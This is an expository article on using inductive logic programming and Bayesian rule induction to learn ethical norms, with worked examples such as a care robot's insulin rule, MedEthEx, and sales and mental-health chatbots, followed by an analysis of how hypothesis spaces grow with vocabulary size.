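# How far symbolic rule learners can scale when they learn norms

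## How a logic-based learner gets a norm from judged cases

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. ILP represents the examples, what is already known about them and the rules it learns as logic programs, whereas most machine learning keeps its examples in tables and its results in numerical weights. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) traces the field to a 1991 paper by Stephen Muggleton. Scientists have used ILP widely since, notably in drug design, where a rule that a chemist can read and criticise is more useful than a prediction alone.

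Researchers in machine ethics, which tries to build machines that can choose ethical actions, adopted inductive logic programming (ILP) because it turns judged cases into rules, and people can often judge a single case more easily than they can write down the norm behind the judgement. The norm learners published so far work in small domains whose facts somebody entered by hand. Whether ILP can serve a robot or an assistant in a setting that nobody has described in advance depends on how the method works, and one small case shows most of the process.

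### Facts, rules and exceptions

Many norm learners write their rules in answer set programming (ASP), a logic programming language with defaults and exceptions. Suppose a care home has the norm that its robot must stay out of residents' rooms, except when a resident has raised the alarm. With two residents, Ada and Ben, and an alarm from Ben, the program is:

```
resident(ada).
resident(ben).
alarm(ben).
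forbidden(enter, X) :- resident(X), not alarm(X).
```

The first three lines are facts. Each applies a predicate, a named property or relation such as `alarm`, to a particular thing. The last line is a rule, in which `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and the capital X is a variable that stands for anyone. A literal is a predicate with its arguments, negated or not. The literal before `:-` is the head of the rule, and those after it form the body.

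The rule expresses its exception with `not`, which is weaker than the "not" of ordinary logic. It is negation as failure, so `not alarm(ada)` holds when nothing in the program yields `alarm(ada)`. D'Asaro (2026), in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial*, explains this as taking absence of evidence for evidence of absence. `forbidden(enter, ada)` therefore follows from the program until someone adds the fact `alarm(ada)`. This reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. It gives ASP a natural way to write a norm with exceptions. The drawback is that the program treats missing information the same way as a definite "no", so `not alarm(ada)` also holds when the alarm is broken.

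The solutions of such a program are its answer sets, consistent sets of facts that the program justifies. To test whether a set S is an answer set, we first replace the variables in each rule with constants. This step, called grounding, gives one copy of the rule for Ada and one for Ben. We then remove every copy that contains `not p` for some p in S, delete the `not` conditions from the remaining copies, and derive everything that follows. S is an answer set exactly when the result equals S. In the example, Ben's copy is removed, Ada's copy becomes "forbidden if Ada is a resident", and the only answer set consists of the three facts and `forbidden(enter, ada)`. Other programs have several answer sets or none. For example, the pair of rules "call the nurse if there is no call to the doctor" and "call the doctor if there is no call to the nurse" has two.

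### The learning task

Whoever wrote that program already had the norm. An ILP system has to find it, and it starts from three inputs. The background knowledge B is a set of facts and rules that the learner takes as given. The examples E divide into positive ones, E⁺, which the learned rules should yield, and negative ones, E⁻, which they should not. The mode declarations M list the predicates that may appear in the head and the body of a learned rule. The task is to find a set of rules H, the hypothesis, within the limits of M, such that

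B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and
B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻,

where ⊨ means "entails". Because an ASP program can have several answer sets, the definition needs a convention about which of them count. Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras (2014), in *Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming*, adopt the lenient one, on which a single suitable answer set is enough. When there is only one answer set, as in the insulin case below, the choice makes no difference.

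Mode declarations are templates for the rules a learner can build. A `modeh` line gives a permitted head, a `modeb` line gives a permitted body literal, and markers inside them specify what each argument can be. A plus sign before a type, as in `+person`, requires a variable that already occurs in the head or earlier in the body. A minus sign allows a new variable, and a dollar sign (a hash in some systems) requires a constant. All the rule sets that can be built from these templates make up the hypothesis space, and the learner cannot learn a rule outside it, however much data it has.

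### Insulin in a care home

*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) applies this to a case adapted from an example by Trevor Bench-Capon. Hal is a robotic assistant in a home for old people, many of them diabetic. Carla, a resident, tells Hal that another resident, Dave, has insulin, and asks Hal to take it for her. The situation is new, so Hal consults Robin, its human teacher. Robin asks whether Hal has any information on whether Dave is diabetic, since taking a diabetic's insulin would harm him.

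The learner's input is six annotated cases:

| Person | Time | Recorded facts | Teacher's verdict on taking the insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | has insulin | unethical |
| p1 | 5 | has insulin, not diabetic | not unethical |
| p2 | 2 | has insulin, not diabetic | not unethical |
| p2 | 7 | has insulin | unethical |
| p4 | 3 | has insulin, not diabetic | not unethical |
| p5 | 4 | has insulin | unethical |

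The background knowledge names seven persons, ten time points (0 to 9) and one action. There are three mode declarations, one for the head and two for the body:

```
modeh  unethical($actionName, +person, +time)
modeb  notdiabetic(+person, +time)
modeb  not notdiabetic(+person, +time)
```

The predicate `notdiabetic` is a single name, despite the "not" in it. It means that somebody has established that this person is not diabetic. The last line puts negation as failure in front of the predicate, so it means that no such information is on record.

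The learning system, XHAIL, works in three steps: abduction, deduction and induction. Ray's *Nonmonotonic abductive inductive learning* extended an existing learner to programs that use negation as failure, which most earlier ILP research had left out.

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. XHAIL looks for facts, each an instance of the declared head, that would explain the examples if added to B. In the insulin case this is trivial, because the facts it needs are the three "unethical" verdicts themselves. The step matters more when the examples concern one predicate and the rules another. For example, Katzouris and colleagues use video of people in a public space. Annotators marked when two people were fighting, but the learner needed rules for when a fight starts and stops. If a fight is present at time 3 and absent at time 2, XHAIL abduces that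 it started at time 2.

In the deductive step each abduced fact becomes the head of a rule, and XHAIL fills the body with every permitted literal that is true in that case. For the first resident the result is:

```
unethical(takeInsulineFrom, p1, 1) :-
    person(p1), time(1), not notdiabetic(p1, 1).
```

The other two verdicts give rules of the same shape, for p2 at time 7 and p5 at time 4. The three rules form the kernel set, the most specific rules within the mode declarations that explain the cases. XHAIL then replaces the persons and times with variables but keeps the action name because of its dollar sign. This produces three copies of the same general rule.

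Older learners such as Progol and Aleph also build a most-specific rule, called the bottom clause, but they build it from one example at a time. Learners of this type commonly set an example aside once a rule covers it. Katzouris and colleagues explain that this is unsafe with negation as failure, because a rule learned later can undo a conclusion that an earlier example relied on, and the learner no longer has that example to check. XHAIL therefore builds its kernel set from all the positive examples at once and searches over whole sets of rules.

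Induction is the shortening of the kernel set. XHAIL attaches a switch to every rule and every condition, and an abductive search looks for the smallest set of switches that still gets all the examples right. Two of the three identical rules are redundant. The condition about diabetes has to stay, since without it the rule would condemn the three permitted cases as well. The output is:

```
unethical(takeInsulineFrom, V1, V2) :-
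    person(V1), time(V2), not notdiabetic(V1, V2).
```

Read aloud: taking insulin from a person is unethical unless the person is known not to be diabetic. (`person` and `time` only fix what the variables range over. A variable that occurs solely under `not` would otherwise have no range.)

The permitted cases mattered as much here as the forbidden ones because XHAIL is biased toward short hypotheses. Had Robin supplied only the three "unethical" verdicts, the shortest rule would have been that taking insulin is always unethical. In the fighting example, the kernel rule for the start of a fight has three conditions: the first person moves abruptly, the second does too, and they are close together. XHAIL keeps only the last, so any two people within 23 pixels of each other on the video frame count as starting a fight. None of the few annotations rules this out. XHAIL can also miss the optimal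 hypothesis, which *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) attributes to choosing the wrong facts in the abductive step.

### What the designer supplied

With these mode declarations, a rule about taking insulin can have four bodies, apart from the type conditions: no condition, `notdiabetic`, `not notdiabetic`, or both together. Only `not notdiabetic` fits the verdicts. The learner found that the rule needed a condition and which of the two it was. Robin's question had already introduced diabetes as relevant, and the designer had turned that question into a predicate, so the mode declarations supplied most of the norm. *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), which compares XHAIL with a different rule learner, counts the mode declarations as a significant piece of background knowledge in their own right.

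The rule's caution also comes from the designer. If the designer had recorded positive diagnoses under a predicate `diabetic`, the obvious rule would have been "unethical if diabetic", and it would not have classified taking Dave's insulin as unethical when the robot had no information about him. *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) added a second, classical negation to logic programs because negation as failure alone gives no direct way to handle incomplete information. With it, a program can distinguish "known to be false" from "not known to be true". Dyoub and colleagues get a similar effect through their choice of predicate name, which determines what the robot does when it has no information.

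Other things are missing from the rule because the designer left them out. Possession of insulin appears in all six cases but in none of the mode declarations, so no learned rule can mention it. Of the 70 combinations of person and time, only three include a record that the person is not diabetic. The rule therefore makes taking insulin unethical in the other 67. Some of these are combinations where the resident has no insulin to take, which is harmless. Leaving out Carla is less harmless, because the rule's head has a place for the person who has the insulin but none for the person who asks for it. The learner therefore cannot add an exception for someone in urgent need, however many cases Robin judges.

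The learner also has trouble with time, because nothing in B carries a fact forward. For example, p2 is recorded as not diabetic at time 2 but is possibly diabetic again at time 7. In a second example from the same paper, set during the COVID-19 pandemic, Hal learns that helping a resident to go out is unethical if the resident is positive at that time. Dyoub and colleagues then describe Hal refusing to take a resident, Sara, to the gym because she tested positive two days before. The learned rule alone does not give this result, because it needs a positive record for the time of the outing, and one of the training cases allows p1 to go out at time 3 straight after a positive record at time 2. Somebody would have to add a rule for how long a test result counts. Katzouris and colleagues supply rules of this kind by hand, as axioms by which a property persists until some event ends it.

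### Why use it for ethics

One argument for ILP in ethics is that professional codes are poorly suited to deductive programming. Principles such as autonomy and non-maleficence are abstract and can conflict, and Dyoub and colleagues think it impossible for experts to write intermediate rules for every situation. Learning from cases removes the need to write them all by hand. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) add in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that ethical rules are defaults with exceptions, that judged examples are scarce, and that people need to understand a machine's reasons before they can trust it. Similar considerations apply in law, where *XAI-LAW* (2026) uses logic programming to model, explain and learn legal decisions.

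The claim about exceptions holds up well, since `not` expresses them directly and the insulin rule states one in a single literal. The claim about readability also holds up. Anyone who reads the rule can see that Carla is missing and that the test for COVID-19 has no duration, and can correct both before the robot acts on the rule. Such faults are much harder to find in a table of weights.

Cropper and Dumančić report that ILP can often generalise from a single example. They contrast this with deep learning, though the contrast is weaker now that language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt. ILP needs few examples because its background knowledge biases it towards some rules and away from others, as Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi note. Six cases are plenty for choosing among four rule bodies, but with a looser vocabulary many more rules would fit the same six verdicts, and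 it would take more verdicts to tell them apart. Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri list the scarcity of training examples among their difficulties and plan to collect a large number of ethical scenarios. XHAIL may not cope with a large collection because it takes all its examples at once. Mitra and Baral (2018), in *Incremental and Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Mutually Distinct Examples*, estimate that 1,000 short reading-comprehension exercises become about 10,000 background facts, and report that XHAIL runs out of memory on an input of that size.

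This method becomes harder to use in a bigger domain for three reasons. First, the number of candidate rules grows, since each new body declaration can combine with all the others. Katzouris and colleagues attribute XHAIL's poor scaling partly to the search over whole sets of rules and partly to the computation that abduction requires. Second, grounding produces more copies of each rule. The insulin rule has 70 ground copies, and adding a second person variable to include Carla would make it 490. Third, the method needs suitable predicates. Somebody had to decide that `notdiabetic` was the relevant property, and in a real care home somebody or something would have to determine whether it was true of each resident at each moment.

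## How large the normative domains in published work are

The insulin rule came from six judged cases and one predicate, which is a typical size for this field. Researchers have used ILP to learn norms since the mid-2000s, and the recent systems are about as small as the early ones. In most of these systems, a person had to describe each case in the learner's vocabulary before learning began, and that description often contained much of the ethical judgement.

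### A patient refuses treatment

An early example is MedEthEx, an advisor for health-care workers that Anderson, Anderson and Armen built for a single dilemma (*An Approach to Computing Ethics*, 2006). A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended, and the professional can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

MedEthEx is based on the ethical theory of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, and MedEthEx is meant to learn this from judged cases. It considers three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. An expert scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction, so the learner receives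 each action as a list of three numbers. It has to define the predicate `supersedes(A1, A2)`, which is true when the first action is ethically preferable to the second.

In the first training case, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses the drug because of a long-standing religious belief. Accepting his refusal scores −2 on harm and +2 on autonomy. The verdict is that the worker should accept it, since the decision is fully the patient's own and concerns his own body. Swapping the two actions in each case also produces a negative example, so four judged cases gave the learner eight examples.

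Anderson and colleagues count 18 possible cases of this dilemma, which matches two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of benefit (2 × 3 × 3). They report that the principle MedEthEx learned from four cases also covered the other 14. This is an efficient use of examples, but an ethicist could have judged all 18 cases in an afternoon and stored the answers in a list, so the principle is useful mainly because people can read and criticise it.

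Scoring the duties takes more ethical judgement than the learning does. During training, the expert decides whether a harm is severe or slight, and whether a refusal is fully autonomous or comes from pain, pressure or an irrational fear. Afterwards, the health-care worker answers a series of questions, and MedEthEx, which never observes a patient, converts the answers into scores using knowledge that the researchers took from ethicists.

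Anderson and colleagues kept the domain narrow on purpose. They preferred a medical code with four duties to Ross's list of seven. They also preferred a field in which ethicists mostly agree, because the system can learn a principle only where the experts agree on the cases. Finally, they preferred an advisor to a machine that acts on its own, because an advisor can serve a select group of people in a limited number of circumstances, and its users can supply the facts of the case. They wrote that getting those facts without a human user was a problem for AI in general.

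Two later systems, EthEL and GenEth, extended the approach. EthEL applies it to eldercare, where its main task is to remind patients to take their medication. GenEth is a more general tool, with which an ethicist develops principles for autonomous systems in several domains by entering dilemmas and judging them. Each clause of a GenEth principle can be traced back to the cases it came from, so a machine could cite those cases to justify an action. Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx and EthEL as adding up weighted duties and choosing the action with the highest total. This does not fit Anderson and colleagues' own account of MedEthEx. They thought linear weights could not express how duties relate to each other, and gave this as a reason for using ILP.

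### Chatbots with two or three predicates

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, apply ILP to a customer-service chatbot. A company's code of conduct may require honesty without explaining which sales replies are dishonest. The chatbot is meant to learn this missing detail from a trainer, who enters customers' requests and possible replies and marks each reply as ethical or unethical. The learning program is ILED, an incremental learner by Katzouris and colleagues that works like XHAIL but takes cases in small batches and revises its rules after each batch.

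The paper follows six cases. In the first, the chatbot presents a product as a healthy way to lose weight, although no evidence supports this. The trainer marks the reply as unethical, and ILED first learns that every reply is unethical, because this is the shortest rule and no case contradicts it yet. Evidence supports the second reply and the trainer allows it, so ILED narrows the rule to replies that lack evidence. The third reply tells the customer that she will become fat without the product. It exploits her emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer marks it as unethical. The fourth exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer allows it. ILED now has two rules, which make a reply unethical if no evidence supports it or if it spreads a false belief. The verdicts in the last two cases agree with both rules.

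Four of the six replies have no text, only names such as `xxx` and `www`. The learner does not need the text because someone has already recorded whether each reply exploits emotions or spreads a false belief. A chatbot in use would have to work this out from the text, which is the difficult part for many sales messages.

Dyoub and colleagues introduce the example with the norm that a company should not stir up fear or sadness to manipulate its customers. In the fourth verdict, however, the trainer allows a reply with the property `exploitEmotions`. Because of this one verdict, the learned rules permit emotional manipulation in any later reply that is truthful and has evidence behind it. Perhaps the trainer took the predicate to mean an innocent appeal to emotion. The researchers ran ILED on a small set of examples they had created themselves and left a test in real conversations for future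 work.

People often disagree about ethical cases, and ILED cannot cope when they do. If two advisers give opposite verdicts on the same facts, no set of rules can satisfy both. Wang, Li and Bao (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts*, modify the learner to deal with this. Their version looks for rules whose most specific forms have the same conditions but different conclusions. It gives each one a score:

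score = positive examples covered − negative examples in conflict

The rule with the higher score stays and the other goes.

Wang and colleagues test this on what they call a "toy ethical dilemma". A teenager writes to a mental-health chatbot, "I am so sad, I want to die." Some people suggest that the chatbot restrain the teenager, and others maliciously suggest that it encourage him. A language parser turns the teenager's message into two facts, `sad` and `want_to_die`, and the learner keeps one rule, under which the chatbot restrains a user who wants to die. The researchers then check this rule against Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to allow harm through inaction, and conclude that the rule is ethical.

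The check is weaker than it looks, because Asimov's law plays no part in the learning. The score only counts examples, so if most of the advisers had been malicious, the same procedure would have kept the rule that encourages suicide. Wang and colleagues recognise a milder form of this problem, that the learned rules tend to reflect what most people agree on, and suggest separate rule sets for regions with different ethical standards.

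Their learner can handle far more data than the chatbot test gave it. In another experiment they used 1,000 examples from CAVIAR, a collection of annotated videos of people meeting, moving together or fighting, and randomly changed some of the annotations to create contradictions. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the accuracy of the learner's positive answers with the share of true positives it finds. F1 on unseen examples was 0.933 with 0.1% of the annotations changed, and 0.664 with 1% changed. Some of the drop may be chance, since the changes were random, but moral verdicts from several people would probably conflict in more than 1% of cases. The simpler ways of handling conflict that Wang and colleagues tried did worse.

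### Learning norms from behaviour

People also learn norms by watching what others do and avoid, without verdicts on those actions. In two studies from 2024, simulated agents learn norms this way. The agents use Bayesian inference, which assigns each candidate rule a probability and updates it with the evidence, but the rules are explicit, as in inductive logic programming.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), agents gather apples in a computer game. The apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, so somebody has to clean it. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including one that says an agent in the role of cleaner must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watches them for 300 steps and has to find out which of 68 candidate norms they follow.

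For each candidate norm ν, the newcomer works out how an agent that obeyed ν would plan its actions, and compares this with what the others do:

P(ν | actions) ∝ P(actions | ν) × P(ν)

Suppose an agent takes a longer route around an apple tree on someone else's land. A norm protecting other agents' apples would help explain the detour, so the newcomer raises the probability of that norm. Every candidate norm starts at a probability of 0.05, and the newcomer adopts a norm once its probability reaches 0.95.

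Several norms can be in force at once, so strictly the newcomer should compare whole sets of norms. But 68 candidate norms form 2⁶⁸ sets, about 3 × 10²⁰, so Oldenburg and Tan update each norm separately, as if it were the only one.

By the end, the newcomer had adopted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of its adopted norms were real. With five real norms, that is about four correct norms and nine false ones. The share of adopted norms that were real fell as the newcomer observed more. It was 47% after a quarter of the time, when the newcomer had found only 25% of the norms in force. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, 6% of the newcomer's adopted norms were real at the end.

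Many of the false norms overlap with real ones. Of the 68 candidates, 28 concern the amount of dirt in the river and differ mostly in the threshold or the agent's role. An agent that cleans at 30% dirt will also seem to obey a norm that requires cleaning at 40%, and because the newcomer treats each norm separately, it counts the same behaviour as evidence for both. Other false norms came from coincidence. The experienced agents' cleaning kept the river from getting more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer never saw them move about in dirtier conditions and sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden then. The newcomer also gave too little weight to a real norm. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner in apples but often failed to catch up with him, and the newcomer's belief in this norm reached only 0.4 on average.

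Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, adapted the method to a simulated vertigo clinic, using records from a real one in Rostov-on-Don. To keep agents from picking up silly norms, which would be unacceptable in medicine, the researchers also had them try out norms and adjust their beliefs according to the results. The agents had to find two protocols: doctors must use three particular diagnostic tests, and chief and assistant doctors must attend a teaching activity every 31 time steps. In each run, the researchers mixed these with six false norms drawn from a list of 30. After 5,000 steps, the average belief of 20 agents was 0.87 in the first protocol and 0.80 in the second, higher than in any of the false norms.

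This result is better than the one in the apple game, but the task was much easier. There were eight candidates instead of 68, and the simulation rewarded agents for following the two real protocols and penalized them for breaking either. Li and colleagues write that agents should eventually be able to find the right protocols without this outside regulation.

### Sizes compared

The table gives the size of each norm-learning test described above that has clear counts. For the two Bayesian studies, the third column gives the number of candidate norms, because the researchers listed these in advance.

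| System and domain | Cases or observations | Predicates, features or candidates | Rules learned | Who judged the cases | Who encoded them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx: patient refuses treatment | 4 of 18 possible cases | 3 duties | one decision principle | project's ethicist, drawing also on two other experts | an ethicist |
| Customer-service chatbot: sales replies | 6 worked cases | 3 predicates | 2 after four cases | a trainer | the researchers |
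| Mental-health chatbot: suicidal teenager | 1 sentence with conflicting advice | 2 predicates | 1 kept | several advisers | a parser, with predicates the researchers chose |
| Apple-gathering game | 300 steps, 3 experienced agents | 68 candidate norms | about 13 adopted, about 4 of them real | nobody | the researchers, through the simulator |
| Simulated vertigo clinic | 5,000 steps, 20 agents | 8 candidate norms per run | 2 real norms ranked highest | nobody | the researchers, with medical experts |

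On this evidence, normative rule learning has been limited to small domains. The ILP systems in the table use at most three predicates or features to describe a case, and they learn from fewer than ten judged cases wherever the count is clear. The Bayesian learners have far more observations, but they choose from short lists that people prepared.

### Too much computation or too few cases

A pessimist could conclude from these numbers that symbolic norm learners will never work for robots or assistants in open-world settings, where objects, situations and relevant properties appear that the designer did not list. Some researchers who build such systems have milder doubts. Li and colleagues call exact inference over their space of norms highly intractable, and add that choosing candidates more carefully would not solve the problem. Oldenburg and Tan accept that their method takes more computation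 than learning by trial and error, though it needs far less experience. They expect language models to make symbolic rules "considerably more scalable", which suggests that they do not find them scalable enough now. Wang and colleagues warn that their learner's record of past cases grows with the input and may slow it down. According to Dyoub and colleagues, the logician Marek Sergot made a similar complaint about an earlier symbolic treatment of the insulin dilemma, which represented it as competing arguments.

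These complaints all concern the resources required or a particular representation, and each of the researchers also proposes a way to make progress. None of them claims that symbolic norm learning is impossible in open settings.

The domains may instead be small because judged cases are scarce, a problem Dyoub and colleagues count among the main challenges of their work. If so, a faster learner will not make larger domains possible.

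A scarcity of ethical examples seems to explain the small domains of the ILP systems in the table better than a lack of computing power does. Wang and colleagues processed 1,000 video examples on a computer with 8 GB of memory, yet their ethical test consisted of one sentence. Even XHAIL, which has a memory limit, could handle many more than four or six ethical cases. It is harder to say how much larger the ethical domains could become before computation limited them, because these papers seldom report running times. They report cases, steps and the quality of the rules instead.

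Scarcity is only part of the explanation. Courts, disciplinary boards and advice columns produce many judged cases, but in prose. Few have been turned into facts with a fixed set of predicates. This takes skilled work for each case, which must be redone if the predicates change.

More verdicts would also add little to the systems in the table as they stand. A thousand further refusals of treatment would still fall into MedEthEx's 18 possible cases. Three yes-or-no properties can distinguish only eight kinds of sales reply, and the two predicates in the mental-health test distinguish four kinds of message. An expert could judge every case in domains this small. Plentiful data can even do harm when the candidate norms overlap. In the apple game, the newcomer kept adopting false norms as it watched.

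The vocabulary therefore limits these systems before the supply of cases does. Covering more situations would require more predicates, which would make both the supply of cases and the amount of computation serious problems. Twenty yes-or-no predicates distinguish about a million kinds of case, far more than any group of experts could judge, and the learner would have to search a space of rules much larger than any in the table.

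## How the number of candidate rules grows

Twenty yes-or-no predicates are a small vocabulary for describing a care home, but they allow tens of thousands of short rules.

Take one fixed head, such as "taking this insulin is forbidden", and n yes-or-no conditions that may appear in the body, each either plainly or after `not`. A body with exactly k conditions involves two choices. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k conditions out of n, and 2ᵏ ways to decide which of them to negate. If a body can have at most L conditions, the number of possible bodies is

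bodies(n, L) = Σ C(n,k) × 2ᵏ, for k from 0 to L.

For two conditions and L = 2 this gives 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, where the 1 is the empty body, which makes the action forbidden in every case. (For the insulin rule, n = 1 and the formula gives three bodies. The fourth one counted earlier combined `notdiabetic` with its own negation, so it could never apply.) For 20 conditions and L = 4 the sum is

1 + 40 + 760 + 9,120 + 77,520 = 87,441.

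With 200 conditions and a limit of four per rule, there are about 1.05 billion possible rule bodies. That is about 12,000 times as many as with 20 conditions, because bodies with four conditions make up most of the total and their number grows roughly as n⁴, where n is the number of conditions. Allowing longer rules also increases the count. With 20 conditions, raising the limit from four to eight gives about 45 million bodies. Removing the limit gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, because each condition can be present, negated or absent.

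A norm usually takes more than one rule, so the learner has to choose a set. Each of R candidate rules is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2ᴿ possible sets. Nine candidates give 512 possible sets. With 87,441 candidates, the number of possible sets has 26,323 digits.

There are fewer distinct norms than rule sets. Two conditions distinguish only four kinds of case, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort the cases into forbidden and allowed, and the 512 rule sets are different ways of writing those 16 norms. Limiting the number of rules in a set also reduces the number of possible sets. *Making sense of sensory input* compares a learner that has such a limit with ILASP, a family of ASP learners from Imperial College London, which considers every subset of its candidates. Even with at most three rules from a list of 87,441, there are about 10¹⁴ sets, which is too many to test one by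 one.

The number of verdicts needed grows much more slowly than the number of rules. If every verdict eliminated half of the remaining candidates, 17 verdicts would identify one rule among 87,441, and 30 would identify one among 1.05 billion. Real cases are less informative than that, and some verdicts are wrong. Even so, if the norm is short, experts would not have to judge each of the million kinds of case that 20 predicates distinguish. The growth in candidate rules mainly increases the amount of computation.

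### Variables

The formula treats each condition as a fixed statement. Norms about people need variables, and a predicate can then appear in several forms. With two variables, `promised` can appear as `promised(X, Y)`, `promised(Y, X)`, `promised(X, X)` or `promised(Y, Y)`. In general, a two-place predicate over v variables can take v² forms, and a one-place predicate can take v.

Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2026), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, work with eight simple relations about numbers and lists. Three take one argument (`odd`, `even` and `int`) and five take two (`head`, `tail`, `len`, `lt` and `succ`). With four variables, these relations give 3 × 4 + 5 × 16 = 92 possible literals. Cropper and colleagues report that allowing at most four literals in a rule gives at least 3,183,545 possible rules, and therefore at least 2 to the power 3,183,545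 hypotheses.

Their figure equals the number of ways to pick four literals out of 92 with repeats allowed. Counting only sets of different literals gives 2,924,014, and some of those differ only in their variable names, so the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. The example also leaves out negation, which norms need for exceptions. Allowing `not` before each literal raises the count to about 46 million.

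### What norms add to the count

The insulin rule had one condition, `notdiabetic`, which could apply only to the person who has the insulin. The table extends this vocabulary, with each row keeping everything from the rows above it. The last column gives the formula's result for L = 4.

| Addition to the vocabulary | Conditions | Candidate rules |
|---|---|---|
| `notdiabetic`, for the owner of the insulin | 1 | 3 |
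| `urgent_need`, for the owner | 2 | 9 |
| both predicates also apply to the person who asks | 4 | 81 |
| `promised(P, Q)`: P has promised insulin to Q | 8 | 1,697 |
| a third person, to whom someone may have promised it | 15 | 25,931 |
| an earlier time as well as the present | 30 | 472,761 |
| the roles of resident, nurse and visitor | 39 | 1,392,171 |
| obligation and permission as well as prohibition | 39 | 4,176,513 |

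The final vocabulary has only six predicates for the rule body, and its rules concern a single action. Including a third person adds more conditions than one might expect, because `promised` then has nine forms instead of four. Including time doubles the number of conditions, even though the table covers only one earlier moment, with fixed roles.

Many of the four million rules are absurd. Some require a person to have promised insulin to herself, or to be both a nurse and a visitor. A designer can exclude such rules in advance, but has to think of each kind of absurdity, and an exclusion that is too broad will also remove rules that are needed.

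The last row triples the count because obligation, prohibition and permission each need their own head. A designer could avoid this by treating every action that is not forbidden as permitted, and an obligation as a prohibition on leaving something undone. The robot could not then distinguish an action that someone has explicitly allowed from one that nobody has considered, which it needs to do in new situations.

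Norms also have exceptions to their exceptions. Suppose Hal may take insulin from a resident who is known not to be diabetic, unless she has promised it to somebody who might be. Without the type conditions, the prohibition is:

```
forbidden(O, A) :- not notdiabetic(O).
forbidden(O, A) :- promised(O, T), not notdiabetic(T).
```

Here O is the owner, A the person asking and T the third person. Further layers of exceptions tend to need longer bodies, and raising the limit from four conditions to six increases the 1.39 million rules for one head to about 229 million. The alternative is to learn separate rules for a new predicate such as `excepted`. Each such predicate adds one head and one condition. With 20 available conditions, adding two of these predicates would raise the number of rules from 87,441 to 390,987, whereas raising the limit to six conditions would bring it to about 3.1 million.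 Naming the exceptions therefore adds fewer candidate rules, but it makes the learner's task less direct. The verdicts show only whether an action is forbidden, not whether `excepted` holds, so the learner has to infer when an exception applied, much as XHAIL had to infer when a fight began.

Duties can also conflict, and the learner then has to rank them. The three duties in MedEthEx can be ranked in six ways and Ross's seven in 5,040, even if the ranking is the same in every situation. ILASP expresses priorities with weak constraints, which penalise an outcome without ruling it out. Each penalty has a priority level, and a lower level matters only when the outcomes tie on all the higher ones. *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2020) illustrates this with a traveller's choices between journeys. ILASP learns that the traveller's first priority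 is to avoid walking through areas with a high crime rating, then to take few buses, and then to walk a short distance. It learns this from pairs of journeys in which the traveller prefers one to the other, just as MedEthEx learned from pairs of actions. Each condition or combination of conditions can be assigned any priority level, so three levels give three times as many candidate constraints as one.

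Another option is to attach a weight to each rule. *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. In its clinical example, one drug relieves a pregnant woman's vomiting to degree 0.7 and another to degree 0.6, but the first is much more likely to cause malnutrition. With R candidate rules and q possible weights, there are (q + 1)ᴿ hypotheses instead of 2ᴿ, because each rule is either absent or present with one of the weights. For nine rules and four weights, that is 1,953,125 instead of 512. Hu and colleagues report that their learner outperforms ILASP on randomly generated tasks, but these tasks had no weights, so the result does not measure how much the larger space slows learning.

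### Listing every rule first

The most direct way to search a hypothesis space is to write out all the rules in it. ASPAL, which Cropper and Dumančić describe as one of the simplest ILP algorithms, generates every rule that the mode declarations allow and gives each one a switch, which is an extra condition containing the rule's number. An ASP solver then looks for the smallest set of switches whose rules explain the examples. XHAIL also uses switches, but only for the rules in its kernel set. According to *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020), ILASP generates its candidate rules in a similar way to ASPAL.

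D'Asaro lists all the candidate rules ILASP generates for a tiny vocabulary with the head `flies`, the conditions `winged` and `penguin`, and one variable. The formula gives nine bodies. ILASP drops the four that have no positive condition, because nothing in them specifies which values the variable can take. It uses each of the remaining five twice, once with the head `flies` and once with no head, which makes ten rules. A rule without a head is a constraint that excludes every answer set in which its body is true.

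The solver does not have to test every set of these rules separately. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* illustrates this with a coin and six candidate rules, which form 64 sets. Three of the rules conclude "heads" and three conclude "tails". If an example requires an answer set with heads and without tails, any solution must contain at least one of the three rules for heads, which eliminates eight sets. A closer analysis shows that two of the rules for tails must be absent and that only two of the rules for heads can help, which leaves 12 sets.

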